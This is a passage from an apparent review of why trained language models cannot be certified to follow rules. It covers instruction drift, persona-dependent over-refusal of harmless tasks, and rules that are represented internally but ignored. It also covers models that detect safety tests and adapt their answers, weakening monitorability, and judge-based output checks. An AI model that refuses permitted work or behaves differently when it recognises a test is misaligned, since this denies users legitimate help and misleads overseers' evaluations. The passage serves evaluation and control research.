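Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Kutomanov's (2026) survey, *Instruction Capacity*, describes a test that required models to follow constraints over 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11 percent with a single constraint and by more than 38 percent with several, though the exact figures are less certain because another model judged the replies. In an earlier test in the survey, a program checked the replies, and average compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points, so the models struggled partly because they had to find instructions scattered through the conversation.

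### Refusals that depend on irrelevant details

A rule about what a model should refuse ought to give the same result however a user phrases a request. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often 16 open models refused harmless classification tasks. Most prompts told the model to answer as a person of a particular gender, race or religion, or as someone with or without a disability. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, refusal rates ranged from 0 to 87 percent across models. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2 percent of these requests with a persona and almost none without one. Refusals were also more frequent for Black and transgender personas than for Christian ones.

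These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the problem had almost disappeared in the newest Llama and Qwen models in the study. But it grew from the first generation of Gemma to the second, so a new version can lose a property that the old one had. The refusals were overly cautious, which is usually less serious than giving harmful answers, but they still show that training had not given these models a stable rule about what to refuse.

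Stronger models show the same problem when scoring allows no exceptions. Kutomanov describes a test that credits a model with a task only if it succeeds on every one of several close variants. GPT-5's score was 18.3 percent lower than under ordinary scoring, the smallest drop of any model, and the largest drop was 61.8 percent.

### Information that does not govern the output

A model can break an instruction that it still represents internally. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can represent a rule it should follow, or evidence its answer should agree with, without that information reliably controlling its output.

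The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the rule or the evidence, and recorded the difference in the residual stream. Adding this difference to a run on the altered prompt restored the original behaviour in 98 percent of cases for rules and 81 percent for evidence, averaged over three models. Differences that did not come from a rule or evidence restored it in only 8 and 34 percent of cases, respectively. The network therefore held the information in a form that later layers could use.

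Whether it changes the answer depends on its effect at the tokens where the answer is decided. Chen and colleagues approximate the shift in a token's log probability much as Liu and Chu did for reworded prompts, but they add up separate contributions that attention heads bring from the rule:

$$\delta \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \Delta B_i$$

where $\Delta B_i$ is the change in one contribution and $g_i$ is the matching gradient. The terms must be large enough, and they must not cancel. Suppose a forbidden word leads an allowed one by 1.0 in log probability, and the rule contributes 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2 in favour of the allowed word. The total is 0.7, so the forbidden word still leads by 0.3. Without the negative term, the total would be 1.1 and the allowed word would win.

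A developer who finds a rule in a model's activations cannot conclude that the output will follow it. This is true even though the formula leaves some effects in an error term, and a better-trained model might give rules enough weight to be followed in nearly every case.

### When a model recognises a test

Every failure rate in this section comes from tests, and a model might behave differently in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often detect tests. Unrealistic data or responses from simulated tools can reveal the test, and the model may then adapt its answers to what the evaluators seem to want.

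Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, its measured failure rate will be 0.5 percent. It has a 22 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and passing them all would seem to show a failure rate below 1 percent. More tests of the same kind would measure the 0.5 percent more precisely but would not reveal the 5 percent failure rate in situations the model believes are real.

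A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, and it may also mistake real use for a test. However, test results alone can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when it notices the test. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow such monitoring are weakening, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

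### Can rare behaviour return?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect exceptions, which follows from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Treat the model as a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted way of behaving, and let *w* be the starting probability of the unwanted one. If each further item in the context is *r* times as probable under the unwanted behaviour, then after *n* items the odds are

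$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{w}{1-w}\; r^{\,n}$$

With *w* at one in a million and *r* = 2, the unwanted behaviour becomes the more likely one after 20 items. Training that makes it a thousand times rarer raises that number only to 30. On this argument, making a behaviour rarer through training delays its return but can't rule it out.

The argument works only if *w* is above zero. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution could in principle write anything. Nobody will ever see an output with a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>, so this matters only if some context can make such an output much more likely.

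The formula also assumes that every item counts equally. In the law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, later demonstrations count for less. If the evidence grew with the square root of *n*, the two thresholds would be about 400 and 900 items. If it levelled off, a rare enough behaviour would never return. Kossen and colleagues found that models' confidence in flipped labels stopped rising, which suggests that the evidence may sometimes level off. A limit on the length or content of prompts could also exclude the contexts that would bring a behaviour back.

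Finally, the argument assumes that training lowers only *w*, though it might lower *r* as well. Arora and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B support this assumption, as do Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, in which a harmless instruction about format made rare misbehaviour common.

These results make exceptions plausible but do not show how often ordinary users will encounter them. People who look for exceptions will find them more often than ordinary users will.

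Amo Alonso and Pavone argue more generally that training cannot certify behaviour that depends on context, because no training procedure can list every user, task and environment in advance. This reason is not sufficient, since a proof can cover cases that nobody has listed. A grammar mask's guarantee holds for every prompt because the mask works the same way whatever the network computes. For trained behaviour, we lack a comparable proof about the network itself.

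### Lower failure rates and outside checks

For many purposes a low failure rate is enough. Cutting the rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent raises the chance that 100 replies all comply from 37 to 99 percent. The progress on word lists and system messages suggests large improvements are possible. But even at a 0.01 percent failure rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, and the actual number could differ if real use doesn't resemble the tests.

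An operator can also use a program to check each reply and withhold those that fail. If the program correctly decides whether a reply meets the requirement, and every reply passes through it, no failing reply reaches the user, however unreliable the model is. But the user may not get a reply at all. If the operator allows five attempts per request, a model that meets the requirement in 90 percent of independent attempts will fail all five in only one of 100,000 requests on average. If the model cannot meet the requirement, every reply will be withheld.

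Many requirements, such as honesty or good medical advice, have no exact test. The operator then has to rely on another model as judge, and because the judge also makes mistakes, its check can't guarantee that a reply meets the requirement. If 1 percent of replies break the rule and the judge misses 5 percent of those, about 5 replies in 10,000 will break the rule and get through. This assumes the judge is no worse on the cases that the model gets wrong. In one study that Kutomanov describes, a judge model rated 65.7 percent of answers as following all ten of their instructions, while a program found that only 21.3 percent did.

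### Feedback during generation

Amo Alonso and Pavone want to correct a model while it is running. They compare this to controlling aircraft and power grids, which were too complicated to model fully. Control theory made such systems dependable by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them continuously. In a language model, a controller could act on the activations as they pass through the layers, on the text as it grows, or on the exchange between the model and its surroundings. They also count training as a form of feedback, but one that acts too slowly to respond to events during a conversation.

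A controller can guarantee that a constraint holds only if it starts in an acceptable state and always has at least one action that leads to another acceptable state. A 100-word limit is easy to guarantee because the controller can always end the reply when it reaches 100 words. This may cut the reply off in the middle of a sentence, though. If the reply must also end with a complete sentence, the controller has to start steering toward an ending earlier.

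Formality is harder to constrain because a controller has to measure it, and a classifier that misjudges some texts will sometimes leave a bad reply uncorrected. The correction also has to work, and it failed when Cheng and colleagues tried to use feedback to make Qwen3-4B's text slightly less formal. Nobody has a measurement reliable enough to guarantee requirements such as never deceiving a user, and a controller that relied on a poor measurement would enforce a good score on it rather than the requirement itself.
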